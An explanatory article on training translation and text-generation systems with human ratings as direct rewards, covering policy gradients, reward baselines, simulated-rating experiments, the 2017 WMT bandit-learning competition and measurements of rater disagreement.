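# User ratings as direct rewards in training translation and text generation, and why they are expensive

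## Ratings used as rewards

Programs that translate or write text can learn from people's ratings of their output. Much of the early research on this concerned machine translation, where ratings are easy to ask for. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) reproduces a Facebook screen as an example of where ratings might come from. The screen shows the German sentence "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt" with a machine translation, "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", which the user can rate from one to five stars. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar system on the shopping site eBay. When Spanish-speaking shoppers moved the mouse over a product's translated title, they saw the English original, five stars and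 the words "rate this translation". Both systems collect a source text, a translation and a rating, in the hope that the rating can be used to improve later translations.

### Ratings, corrections and reference translations

A translation system normally learns from pairs of sentences, which give it much more information than a single number would. Each pair consists of a source sentence and a reference translation, written by a person. Training goes through the reference word by word and adjusts the system's parameters (the numbers inside its neural network) to make each next word more probable. This is supervised learning, and it needs a correct answer for every example.

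References are also used to grade systems, usually with BLEU. This automatic score, usually given from 0 to 100, measures the overlap between a machine translation and a reference. It counts how many of the output's words and runs of two, three and four words also occur in the reference, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. It does not measure meaning. If the reference is "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", the output "A violent storm hits the capital" shares only two of its six words with the reference, though it means much the same. The nonsensical "Heavy thunderstorm under the capital" shares four of its five. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that an output worded differently from the reference gets a low BLEU score even when it is what the user wanted.

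A correction, or post-edit, falls between a full reference and a bare score. A person repairs the machine's output instead of translating from scratch. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) illustrates how much information each kind of feedback contains. The Portuguese source says that the best food in the world is Portuguese, but the machine's version is "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." A rater might give it 0.7. An annotator who marks errors would flag "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. A corrector would replace them with "best" and "is". A system that receives only the 0.7 can't tell which word was wrong, or even whether the problem was meaning or grammar.

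Ratings are useful mainly because people can produce them quickly. Someone who reads both languages can judge a translation much faster than write one, as Nguyen and colleagues argue, and even a paid rating costs much less than a professional translation. Raters also need less skill. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) states that laypeople can supply scores, whereas references and post-edits take professional expertise. Some of the raters that Nguyen and colleagues have in mind may not even be bilingual, which limits what they can judge. A reader with no Portuguese will notice that "food ... are" is bad English but won't know that the source praised the food.

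A service that already shows translations to the public can collect scores from its users without paying anyone. Star ratings are explicit feedback, which users give on purpose. The service can also record implicit feedback, which is inferred from behaviour such as clicking on a translated title or copying a translation without changing it.

In some situations, people can only give a score. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, mention live speech translation, where a listener has time only for a quick verdict. They also say that learning from scores shouldn't be expected to beat learning from full references. Ratings are meant for texts and languages that lack references. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence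 Reinforcement Learning*, describe the hope that people will supply far more ratings than references and that the quantity will make up for the weaker signal.

### One score for one output

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and changes to earn higher rewards on average. A person's rating can be that number, and it is called a direct reward when it is used as the reward for the same output that the person saw. Supervised learning has no obvious use for a rating such as 0.7, since the rating doesn't provide a correct answer to imitate.

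The system in training is called the policy. For a translator, the policy is a probability distribution over possible translations *y* of a source sentence *x*, and the system builds it up one word at a time:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Given the German sentence above, the policy might start with "Heavy" with probability 0.6 and "Violent" with probability 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over all other words. The first word then changes the probabilities for the second. Sampling means drawing each word at random according to these probabilities, so the same source sentence usually yields "Heavy thunderstorm" but sometimes yields something else. Training aims to produce a policy whose sampled translations have the highest expected reward, E[R(y, x)], where R is the rating. The same description applies to summarisation, where *x* is a document and *y* is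 its summary, and to chat, where *x* is the conversation so far and *y* is the assistant's reply.

The randomness matters because a system that always gives its most probable translation gets no ratings to show whether another would have scored better. Researchers call trying new outputs exploration and repeating ones that already score well exploitation. The more widely a policy spreads its probability across translations, the more it explores and the less it exploits, but it also shows people worse translations in the meantime.

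The problem is hard because the user rates only the one translation they see. The system receives neither a correct translation nor scores for any alternatives. This is called bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler who pulls one machine's arm learns what that machine paid and nothing about the others.

Each possible output is an arm, so the number of arms is enormous. Nguyen and colleagues take a sentence of 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and a vocabulary of 50,000. With 50,000 choices for each position, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible outputs, and exactly one of them gets a score. Longer texts have even more possible outputs. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, give the example of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, where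 the number of possible outputs has 448 digits.

These figures somewhat overstate the practical difficulty, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish and a competent system gives them almost no probability. Researchers therefore almost always train the policy first on whatever references they have, often from a different kind of text, and introduce ratings only once it translates tolerably well. The system then uses the ratings to choose among plausible translations rather than among all strings of words. Even so, a five-star scale distinguishes only five levels of quality, while a 20-token reference specifies one token out of 50,000 at each of 20 positions. The rating also applies to the whole sentence, so the system needs many ratings to learn which words raised or lowered the score.

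### Experiments with simulated ratings

Most early experiments on "human feedback" in translation used simulated ratings instead of human raters. The experimenters took sentences that already had reference translations, hid the references from the system, and let it translate. They then computed BLEU or a similar score against the hidden reference and gave the system only that score.

Sokolov and colleagues took a system trained on proceedings of the European Parliament and adapted it to translate news commentary. The system had a list of candidate translations for each sentence, and it learned to rank them better from the simulated score of one candidate at a time. BLEU on unseen news text rose from 25.8 to 27.1. A system with full access to news references reached 28.5, so the single scores closed a little under half of the gap. Another method, which learned from judgments of which of two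 outputs is better (pairwise comparisons), reached 27.3 but needed feedback on two outputs for each sentence. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler then applied the approach to neural networks for French-to-English translation. They reported gains of 4.08 BLEU points on news commentary and 5.89 on transcripts of TED talks, again from simulated ratings.

These results show that a learning algorithm can improve a system from one number per sentence, which was far from obvious given the size of the output space. They are much weaker evidence about learning from people's ratings. BLEU gives the same translation the same score every time, while human raters can get bored or misread the question. The experiments also use BLEU to judge the final system, so the system is trained on more or less the same measure it is tested on. Real raters may care about other things. The simulation also needs a reference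 translation for every sentence, which is the expense that ratings were meant to avoid.

Researchers knew this. Nguyen and colleagues called it "highly unrealistic" to assume that the score a system receives is exactly the score it should maximise. They distorted their BLEU scores to resemble ratings from inconsistent or harsh people, but their ratings were still simulated. In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues described their eBay study as the first real-world application of these methods to neural translation.

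### Three ways to train on ratings

When real people do the rating, a developer has to decide when to use the ratings in training and whether to train the policy on them directly. There are broadly three options.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Online training | One source sentence, the policy's own translation of it, and a person's rating of that translation | A slightly changed policy, which translates the next sentence |
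| Logged learning | A stored collection of source sentences, an earlier system's translations, and the ratings users gave them | A new policy, which developers can test before release |
| Reward model | A limited set of human judgments, then as many unrated source sentences as the developer likes | A model that predicts the score of any output, then a policy trained on those predictions |

Online training is the textbook version of reinforcement learning, and most of the simulations imitate it. The policy translates, a person rates the translation, the policy is updated, and the cycle repeats. The ratings always apply to what the current policy produces, but someone has to be available at every step. Online training is also dangerous in a public product, because users may rate maliciously or carelessly, and the system would learn from their ratings before anyone had checked them. Kreutzer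 and colleagues, in their overview of learning from deployed systems, consider such live updating too risky, citing Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users steered into abusive posts in 2016.

Learning from logged ratings removes that risk because developers review the ratings before training on them. However, the log covers only the translations that the earlier system showed to users. If that system always showed its most probable translation, as commercial systems generally do, the log contains no ratings for the different translations a new policy might produce.

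Ratings can also be used to train a reward model, which predicts the score a person would give. The policy then learns from these predictions, and the reward model can score any number of translations that nobody has rated. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler expected this to be the simpler problem to tackle first, since predicting a score for a translation is arguably easier than producing a good one. However, because the policy is trained to raise the predicted score, training it for too long can keep raising that score while real quality falls, which is known as overoptimisation.

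The three routes can overlap. For instance, a developer can fit a reward model to a log and use its predictions for translations that the log doesn't contain.

### Cheap and prohibitively expensive

Published papers seem to disagree about how expensive user ratings are. The eBay study describes user ratings and clicks as "cheap and abundant". Nguyen and colleagues write that ratings from non-experts are easy to collect, and call only stronger kinds of feedback "prohibitively expensive". In the same year, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the same phrase for human feedback as a direct reward. They were training systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots, and thought the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude before the method became practical. *Bridging the Gap*, which is about language,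 also refers to the "prohibitive cost" of collecting direct feedback from people.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler express both views in one paper. They conclude that ratings can be obtained quickly and cheaply from non-professionals, but a few pages earlier they describe the number of ratings that people can supply in a reasonable time as "tiny" compared with the millions of sentences used in ordinary translation training.

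## How one rating updates the model

The cost of training on ratings depends on how many ratings the system needs, and so on how much it can learn from each one. In online training, each rating leads to one small change in the policy's parameters. This change usually follows the policy gradient, which makes a sampled translation more probable in proportion to its rating.

### The policy gradient

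In each round, the system receives a source sentence *x*, samples a translation *y* from the policy, p(y | x), receives a score R(y) and uses it to change its parameters, written θ. The expected reward for *x* is the sum, over all possible translations, of each translation's probability times its rating:

J(θ) = Σ p(y | x) R(y)

To raise J, the system needs its gradient, ∇J, which is the slope of J with respect to each parameter. The rating that a person gives to a particular translation doesn't depend on the parameters. Only the probabilities do, so

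∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum, because it needs a rating for every possible translation. There is a way round the problem, though. The slope of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, which means that ∇p equals p ∇log p. Putting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σ p(y | x) R(y) ∇log p(y | x) = E[R(y) ∇log p(y | x)]

This is an average over translations that the policy itself samples. A single sampled translation with its rating therefore gives an estimate of the gradient. The estimate is usually far off, but it is unbiased, meaning that many such estimates average out to the true gradient. The system takes a small step in the estimated direction:

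θ ← θ + α R(y) ∇log p(y | x)

Here α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The formula doesn't use the slope of R. As Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, R can therefore be a person's opinion, which has no formula to differentiate.

If the sampled translation were a reference, supervised training would take the step α ∇log p(y | x). The policy gradient multiplies this step by the rating, so a translation rated 0.2 produces a step one-fifth as large as it would if it were a reference. Since log p(y | x) is a sum over the words of the translation, every word gets the same multiplier, including the wrong ones.

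### Three candidate translations

Suppose the policy considers only three translations of "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt", and each translation has a fixed score that every rater would give it.

| Candidate | Probability | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Violent weather over the capital" | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B: "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C: "Heavy thunderstorm under the capital" | 0.2 | 0.2 |

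The expected reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.61. Training should move probability towards B, away from C, and very slightly away from A, whose reward is just below average.

In this example, the policy stores one parameter, called a logit, for each candidate. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results sum to 1. The slope of the sampled candidate's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability. With respect to any other candidate's logit, the slope is minus that other candidate's probability. If the policy samples A, the slopes for A, B and C are +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. Multiplying them by A's rating of 0.6 gives updates of +0.30, −0.18 and −0.12.

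With a learning rate of 1 (far larger than anyone would use in practice), this update raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.61, although A is below average. If the policy samples C instead, the update raises the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.24, because even C's low rating of 0.2 is positive. When all ratings are positive, each update makes the sampled translation more probable. Good translations still become the most probable in the long run, but only because their increases are larger.

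### Subtracting a baseline

The remedy is to compare each rating with an expected one. The system subtracts a reward baseline *b* from the rating before it makes the update:

θ ← θ + α (R(y) − b) ∇log p(y | x)

A rating above the baseline now makes a translation more probable, and a rating below it makes the translation less probable. The table shows the updates to the logits of A, B and C with no baseline and with a baseline of 0.61.

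| Sampled candidate | Updates to A, B, C without a baseline | Updates to A, B, C with a baseline of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| A (half the time) | +0.300, −0.180, −0.120 | −0.005, +0.003, +0.002 |
| B (30% of the time) | −0.450, +0.630, −0.180 | −0.145, +0.203, −0.058 |
| C (20% of the time) | −0.100, −0.060, +0.160 | +0.205, +0.123, −0.328 |
| Average | −0.005, +0.087, −0.082 | −0.005, +0.087, −0.082 |

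With the baseline, sampling A barely changes the probabilities, which is right because A is almost exactly average in quality. Sampling C now lowers C's probability from 0.20 to 0.13 at the same exaggerated learning rate.

The averages in the last row are identical, and this is no accident of the numbers. The baseline contributes −b ∇log p(y | x) to each update, and the average of ∇log p over the policy's own samples is always zero:

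Σ p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x) = Σ ∇p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so any parameter change that raises some of them must lower others by the same total amount. The argument holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled translation, though the baseline may depend on the source sentence.

The baseline reduces how widely individual updates scatter around their average. In the example, their variance (summed over the three logits) falls from 0.251 to 0.038. Averaging over several ratings divides the variance by the number of ratings, so a system without the baseline would need between six and seven times as many ratings to estimate the direction of improvement equally well. The example assumes perfectly consistent raters, so all of the scatter comes from sampling translations. Disagreement between real people adds to it.

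The true expected reward is unknown, so systems commonly use the running average of all ratings so far. This estimate is crude because some sentences are harder than others. If the best available translation of a difficult sentence earns 0.4 and the running average is 0.61, the system will lower the probability of every translation it tries for that sentence, including the best one. A more elaborate system can train a second network to predict the expected rating for each source sentence.

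Baselines are typically used to lower variance, but they can also change which option the policy settles on. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared baselines that produce exactly the same variance and got different results. Its test problem also had three options, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy began with a strong preference for the worst. When the baseline was half a point below the value that minimises variance, some of the fifteen runs ended with a policy that always chose the 0.7 option. When it was half a point above that value, all fifteen runs found the best option, though this can take longer. A low baseline leaves most rewards positive, so the policy soon settles on whatever it happened to try first, whereas a high baseline makes most updates negative, which keeps the policy trying other options.

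Even the baseline with the lowest possible variance sometimes led to the wrong option, because it can lie below the second-best reward. For the three translations above, this baseline is 0.587, so sampling A, which is rated 0.6, would still make A slightly more probable. Chung and colleagues proved their main results for the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps for improbable options, but they saw similar behaviour from the ordinary policy gradient in experiments. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the expected reward can ensure that the natural variant reaches the best policy, and attributes this to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance.

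### From linear systems to neural networks

Researchers first applied this method to statistical translation systems, which have far fewer parameters than neural networks. In Sokolov and colleagues' News Commentary experiment, the policy sampled each sentence's translation from a list of up to 5,000 candidates. Each candidate's logit was a weighted sum of 15 features, such as its length and its probability under a statistical model of English, and training adjusted only the 15 weights. ∇log p is then the features of the sampled translation minus the average features of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities.

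They expressed the feedback as a loss, 1 − BLEU, and moved the weights away from the sampled translation in proportion to that loss. This is the same as using BLEU as the reward with a baseline of 1. Every imperfect translation becomes less probable when the policy samples it, and a perfect one causes no update. Good translations become more probable only when the policy samples bad ones. The improvement of 1.3 BLEU points took 100 passes over 43,194 sentences, or about 4.3 million simulated scores, to adjust 15 weights.

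A larger linear system improved less. In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) used a model with about 200,000 active features and re-ranked its whole space of possible translations after each update. After 370,000 scores, BLEU had risen from 26.5 to 26.7, compared with 28.3 from tuning on references. Training on pairwise comparisons instead raised it to 27.3 after 115,000 rounds. Updates from comparisons had about an eighth of the variance of updates from single scores, which Sokolov and colleagues suggest may explain the difference.

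The same study also tested the method without pre-training, on the easier task of marking the noun phrases in a sentence. The program started with all its weights at zero and needed 7.5 million scores to reach 0.923 on a standard accuracy measure, close to the 0.935 of a fully supervised program.

Kreutzer and colleagues applied the method to neural networks. The update rule stays the same, but ∇log p is computed through all the layers of the network. They first trained their system on 1.6 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, then simulated the scores with a metric related to BLEU. The systems that made the gains mentioned earlier, 4.08 BLEU points on News Commentary and 5.89 on TED, subtracted a running average of past scores from each new score. Without this baseline, they gained 2.89 and 4.18 points. Across all the set-ups, the baseline added about one point.

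These gains are much larger than those of the linear systems, but they still required many scores. The News Commentary system rose from 27.2 to 31.3 BLEU over about 755,000 sampled translations, or nearly 19 passes through its roughly 40,000 training sentences. Real users would have to rate nearly 19 translations of each sentence, which a simulation can score automatically. Ordinary training on the references for the same sentences reached 33.3 BLEU in about four passes.

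Training on scores had one advantage over training on references: the system forgot less. As it adapted to News Commentary, its BLEU score on parliamentary text fell by about two points when it trained on scores and by nearly five when it trained on references.

### Gains without informative rewards

A rise in BLEU after this kind of training doesn't prove that the system learned from its scores. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English system with rewards based on BLEU, and its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, which carries no information about quality, the score rose to 30.72.

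The three-candidate example shows how this can happen. A constant reward without a baseline makes whatever the policy samples more probable, and the policy mostly samples outputs that are already probable. The average update is zero, but the policy still tends to drift towards those outputs. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, and think that a peakier distribution can improve BLEU by itself. When they subtracted a constant baseline to bring the expected reward to zero, their system stopped improving, which also suggests that the scores weren't responsible for the gain.

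Their other objection is that learning is slow, because a policy can only learn that a word is good by sampling it, and it rarely samples words with low probability. They simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, where the correct token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens earned 1 and the rest earned nothing. After 100,000 updates, the correct token was the most probable one only if it had started in second place. In their real translation system, when the correct word wasn't the first choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. On this evidence, ratings can help a system choose a word that it already ranks near the top, but they can hardly teach it one that it would almost never have used.

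Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied with experiments in which the system had more to learn. Choshen and colleagues had rewarded their system on the same kind of text it had already trained on. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer did the same, BLEU rose by about half a point at most. They then took a system pre-trained on general text and adapted it to transcribed talks, again with simulated scores. A constant reward barely improved the starting BLEU of 20.4. BLEU rewards raised it to 22.6 without a baseline and to 24.5 with a running average subtracted as the baseline, so both the rewards and the baseline mattered there. A related method that scores five sampled translations of each sentence reached 27.1, but with human raters it would need five ratings per sentence. Training on references reached 29.4.

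So the scores contain usable information when the text is new to the system. The objection about speed still holds, though. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that more exploration can move correct words up from low ranks, but they report that all of these methods would fail if training started from a random policy, because it would never sample a translation that earned any reward.

### The 2017 competition

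The largest of these tests was a competition that Amazon and Heidelberg University organised at the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2017) describe it in *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation*. Entrants started with German-to-English systems trained mostly on news and similar text, and had to adapt them to Amazon product descriptions. A server sent out 1,297,974 German sentences. For each sentence, the entrant's system returned one translation and received one score between 0 and 1 before it could request the next. Systems went through the data only once, unlike in the earlier simulations, which used repeat passes.

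The scores were again simulated, this time with a version of BLEU for single sentences. Post-editors had written the hidden references following Amazon's rules for readable product pages, so the references were often far from literal. For "brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden" ("burn time: at least 40 hours"), the reference was "40 hour minimum burn time", so a correct literal translation would have scored poorly. In about half of the data, the English was the original and the post-editor had worked on the German.

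The organisers added up all the scores that each system received. This cumulative reward includes the low scores for poor translations that a system tries out in order to learn.

| System | Cumulative reward | Average per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| German source copied unchanged | 64,482 | 0.05 |
| Statistical system, static | 229,622 | 0.177 |
| Best of three statistical online learners | 225,535 | 0.174 |
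| Neural system, static | 222,066 | 0.171 |
| Same neural system, learning online | 237,663 | 0.183 |
| Same neural system, learning online with a running-average baseline | 212,703 | 0.164 |
| Maryland system with selected training data, essentially static | 248,333 | 0.191 |
| Neural system trained on the references | 780,580 | 0.601 |

The best online neural learner collected 7% more reward than the static system it started from, while all three statistical learners collected less than theirs. Sokolov and colleagues conclude that both kinds of learner could outperform their static versions, but on cumulative reward only the neural kind did.

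The improvement closes less than 3% of the gap to the system trained on references. However, that system was trained on the same sentences the organisers used to score it, so its score of 0.6 partly reflects memorising and is not a realistic target.

More surprisingly, the running-average baseline hurt performance. The neural learner with the baseline finished about 25,000 points behind the one without it, and behind the static system too, although the same technique had added about a point of BLEU in the earlier experiments. Different scoring may explain part of this, because the earlier experiments measured only the finished system, whereas cumulative reward covers every translation along the way. A baseline pushes the policy away from below-average samples and can keep it exploring for longer, which lowers the total reward when every sample counts.

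The winning online learner also reduced its exploration. After 700,000 sentences, it began to lower the temperature of its policy, which controls how strongly the softmax favours the most probable words. It multiplied the temperature by 0.99 with each new sentence and reduced the learning rate even faster. Within a few hundred sentences, it had practically stopped exploring and learning, and it used what it had already learned for the remaining half a million or more. It probably lost little, since across all the entries most of the learning happened in the first 100,000 sentences.

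The system with the highest total among the entrants barely used the scores. Sharaf, Feng and colleagues (2017), of the University of Maryland, describe it in *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task*. They collected German product descriptions from the competition server and retrained their translation system on the sentences in the general training data that most resembled them. This required source sentences from the new domain but no ratings of translations. The entry was a random mixture of six versions of the system, and the versions' average scores per sentence ranged from 0.181 to 0.201.

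The ranking alone is a poor guide to whether selecting data beats learning from scores, because the Maryland team started with a stronger system. Even its version trained on all the general data averaged 0.187, more than the best online learner. Comparing each system with its own starting point is fairer. Data selection added about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and online learning from scores added about 1.2 points to the organisers' neural system, after subtracting the loss from exploration. The gains are similar, but online learning required up to 700,000 scored translations, while data selection required none.

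The Maryland team also tried to add online learning to data selection. Their learner used a critic, a second network that predicts the final score from the source sentence and the words translated so far. This prediction is the baseline for the next word, so a word becomes more probable only when the final score is higher than the critic predicted before that word.

At first this made the translations worse. The data-selection system normally produced the most probable word at each step, but the online learner had to sample words to explore. Sampling lowered its score by about 3 BLEU points, even though the team had set the temperature to two-thirds to limit exploration. On development data, the learner needed about 40,000 rated sentences to return to its original quality. In a live service, users would have had to read and rate that many translations, most of them while quality was lower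 than before.

The true number of ratings is higher still, because Sharaf and colleagues had already trained the critic on 320,000 scores, gathered by running eight earlier systems on the development server. They acknowledge that this pretraining may have made the early results look too good. A programming error also sent some translations to the server in the wrong order and left the final evaluation incomplete, so it is unknown how the learner would have done over the full 1.3 million sentences.

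## How much raters disagree and what that does to training

The simulations described so far mostly gave a translation the same score every time, and the three-candidate example assumed that all raters would agree. Real raters often disagree about a translation, and many change their own rating when they see it again. This variation adds noise to the updates, so the system needs more ratings to learn the same thing.

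### Measuring agreement

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler measured this noise using 400 German sentences from TED talks, each translated into English by the same two systems. Sixteen people rated translations from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). In a separate task, 14 people compared the two translations of each sentence and chose the better one or stated no preference. All the raters were university students fluent in German and English, and none saw a reference translation. A quarter of the items appeared twice, in different parts of the task, so the researchers could also check how consistent each rater was.

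They reported agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much raters disagree about the same item with how much they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For star ratings, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same translation. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the collection. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, 0 if two ratings of the same translation are as far apart, on average, as two ratings picked at random, and negative if they are further apart.

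Suppose one rater gives four translations 5, 5, 4 and 3 stars, and a harsher rater gives them 3, 3, 2 and 1. Their ratings always differ by two stars, so Dₒ is 4. For the eight ratings together, Dₑ is 3.86, which makes alpha 1 − 4/3.86, or −0.04. By this measure they don't agree at all, although they rank the translations identically. Standardising the ratings, by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation, gives the two raters identical scores and raises alpha to 1.

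| Type of judgment | Alpha between raters | Average alpha within raters |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.2308 | 0.4014 |
| Five-point ratings, standardised | 0.2820 | 0.4014 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 0.2385 | 0.5085 |

An alpha of 0.23 is low. It means the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same translation was 77% of that between two ratings picked at random. Standardising the ratings helped, so some raters were harsher than others, but most of the disagreement remained. The translations may even have been easier to judge than usual, because Kreutzer and colleagues picked pairs of similar length with very different automatic quality scores.

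The students found comparisons slightly easier than star ratings, as researchers often expect. On a ten-point scale of easiness, they gave comparisons 5.69 and star ratings 4.8. They were also more consistent with themselves when comparing, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Agreement between raters was almost the same for both tasks.

These figures show roughly where the disagreement comes from. After standardisation, about 28% of the variation in star ratings is common to all raters. Raters reproduce about 40% of the variation in their own ratings, so perhaps 12% reflects stable personal opinions. The remaining 60% is inconsistency within individual raters. The two kinds of alpha aren't strictly shares of the same total, but the gap between 12% and 60% is large enough to suggest that inconsistency matters more than differences of opinion.

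Averaging several people's ratings of the same translation reduces inconsistency. If their errors are independent, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* ratings as nα / (1 + (n − 1)α). With α = 0.28, averaging six ratings would give a reliability of 0.70, and averaging 16 would give 0.86.

Some translations are much harder to judge than others. Raters agreed about obvious mistakes, such as one system's translation of a defibrillator as an "abalone aed". They disagreed strongly about a translation that left out a sentence of the source and consisted only of "Find out how you would survive." The remaining English is faultless, so the rating depends on how heavily a rater penalises the omission. Several raters said that weighing different types of error was the hardest part of the task. When raters compared two translations, the difficult pairs were nearly identical,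 such as two that differed mainly in whether a pension plan offered "something" or "anything" between two and 59 funds.

Kreutzer and colleagues then removed the raters who were least consistent with themselves. Keeping eight of the 16 star raters raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.51. For comparisons, keeping five of the 14 raters raised it from 0.24 to 0.39. Removing the most disputed translations instead, up to 30% of the total, raised agreement to 0.32 for ratings and 0.35 for comparisons. The gains may be smaller for a new group of raters, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing these results. Filtering raters also discards at least half of them and requires people to judge the same items twice. That would be hard to ask of shoppers on a live service such as eBay, where star ratings proved unreliable.

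### Recent measurements

Professional raters of modern systems don't agree much better. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, had professionals mark the errors in translations for 70 language pairs and computed a score from the marks. For nearly all of the pairs, agreement between raters fell below an alpha of 0.667, the minimum researchers often require for even tentative conclusions. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, it was close to zero or negative. Almaghout and colleagues caution that the threshold may be unrealistic for such a subjective task. Their texts were also long, typically well over 100 words, which gives raters more to disagree about than a single sentence does.

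Almaghout and colleagues found that raters disagreed more about minor errors than major ones in public data from the 2023 and 2025 WMT evaluations, but more about major errors in their own 70 language pairs. Disagreement about minor errors matters for training because, as a system improves, a larger share of its remaining mistakes is minor. The difference between two good translations may then be smaller than the variation in ratings of either one.

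Judgments of other machine-written text are also noisy, though the studies measure this in different ways:

- *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) had people rate interpretations that language models had written for qualitative research. The reliability of a single rating was between 0.49 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and averaging several people's ratings raised it to an acceptable level.
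- In *TaP* (2025), people compared two chatbot responses to the same prompt, with ties allowed. Raters agreed in almost 80% of cases, against 60% to 75% in the work it uses for comparison. These percentages look better than the alphas partly because they don't correct for chance. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time.
- *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten chatbot users to repeat their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% where they had originally called one response much better, and only 59% where they had called it slightly better.

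Carelessness doesn't explain all of this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, and they repeated their exact overall rating in only 16 of 24 cases. But they gave the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 cases where the two responses were identical, which were included as a check, so they were evidently paying attention and were consistent when the answer was obvious.

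Raters can also agree almost perfectly. When nine people rated 300 model responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the average correlation between their ratings was 0.967. Agreement depends heavily on the task and the texts. Equally careful raters will agree more on a set with both excellent and terrible responses than on a set of similar ones. To know how noisy ratings will be, a developer has to measure the noise on the policy's own outputs.

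### Rater noise in the policy gradient

The effect of this noise on training follows from the update rule. Let R(y) now be the average rating that a large group of people would give translation *y*. One person gives the rating r = R(y) + ε, where ε is that person's error. Suppose that ε is zero on average, has variance σ² and doesn't depend on which translation the policy sampled. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the update is

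(r − b) ∇log p(y | x) = (R(y) − b) ∇log p(y | x) + ε ∇log p(y | x)

Since ε is zero on average, the noise leaves the average update unchanged. It also makes the two terms on the right uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

variance of the update = Var[(R(y) − b) ∇log p(y | x)] + σ² E[‖∇log p(y | x)‖²]

Here ‖∇log p‖² is the sum of the squared slopes over all the parameters. The part with R(y) comes from sampling, because the policy might have produced a better or worse translation, and the part with σ² comes from the rater. The baseline *b* appears only in the sampling part, so even a perfect baseline can't reduce the noise from raters.

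Suppose ratings of the three translations of "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt" have a standard deviation of 0.25. The sums of squared slopes are 0.38 for A, 0.78 for B and 0.98 for C. Their average, weighted by the translations' probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, is 0.62. The rater part is therefore 0.25² × 0.62, or 0.039.

| Method | Variance from sampling | Variance from raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
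| One rating, no baseline | 0.251 | 0.039 | 0.290 |
| One rating, baseline of 0.61 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.077 |
| One translation rated by four people, with baseline | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.048 |
| Four sampled translations, one rating each, with baseline | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.019 |

With perfectly consistent raters, the baseline reduces the number of ratings needed by a factor of six to seven. With noisy raters, that factor falls below four, and the raters cause half of the remaining variance.

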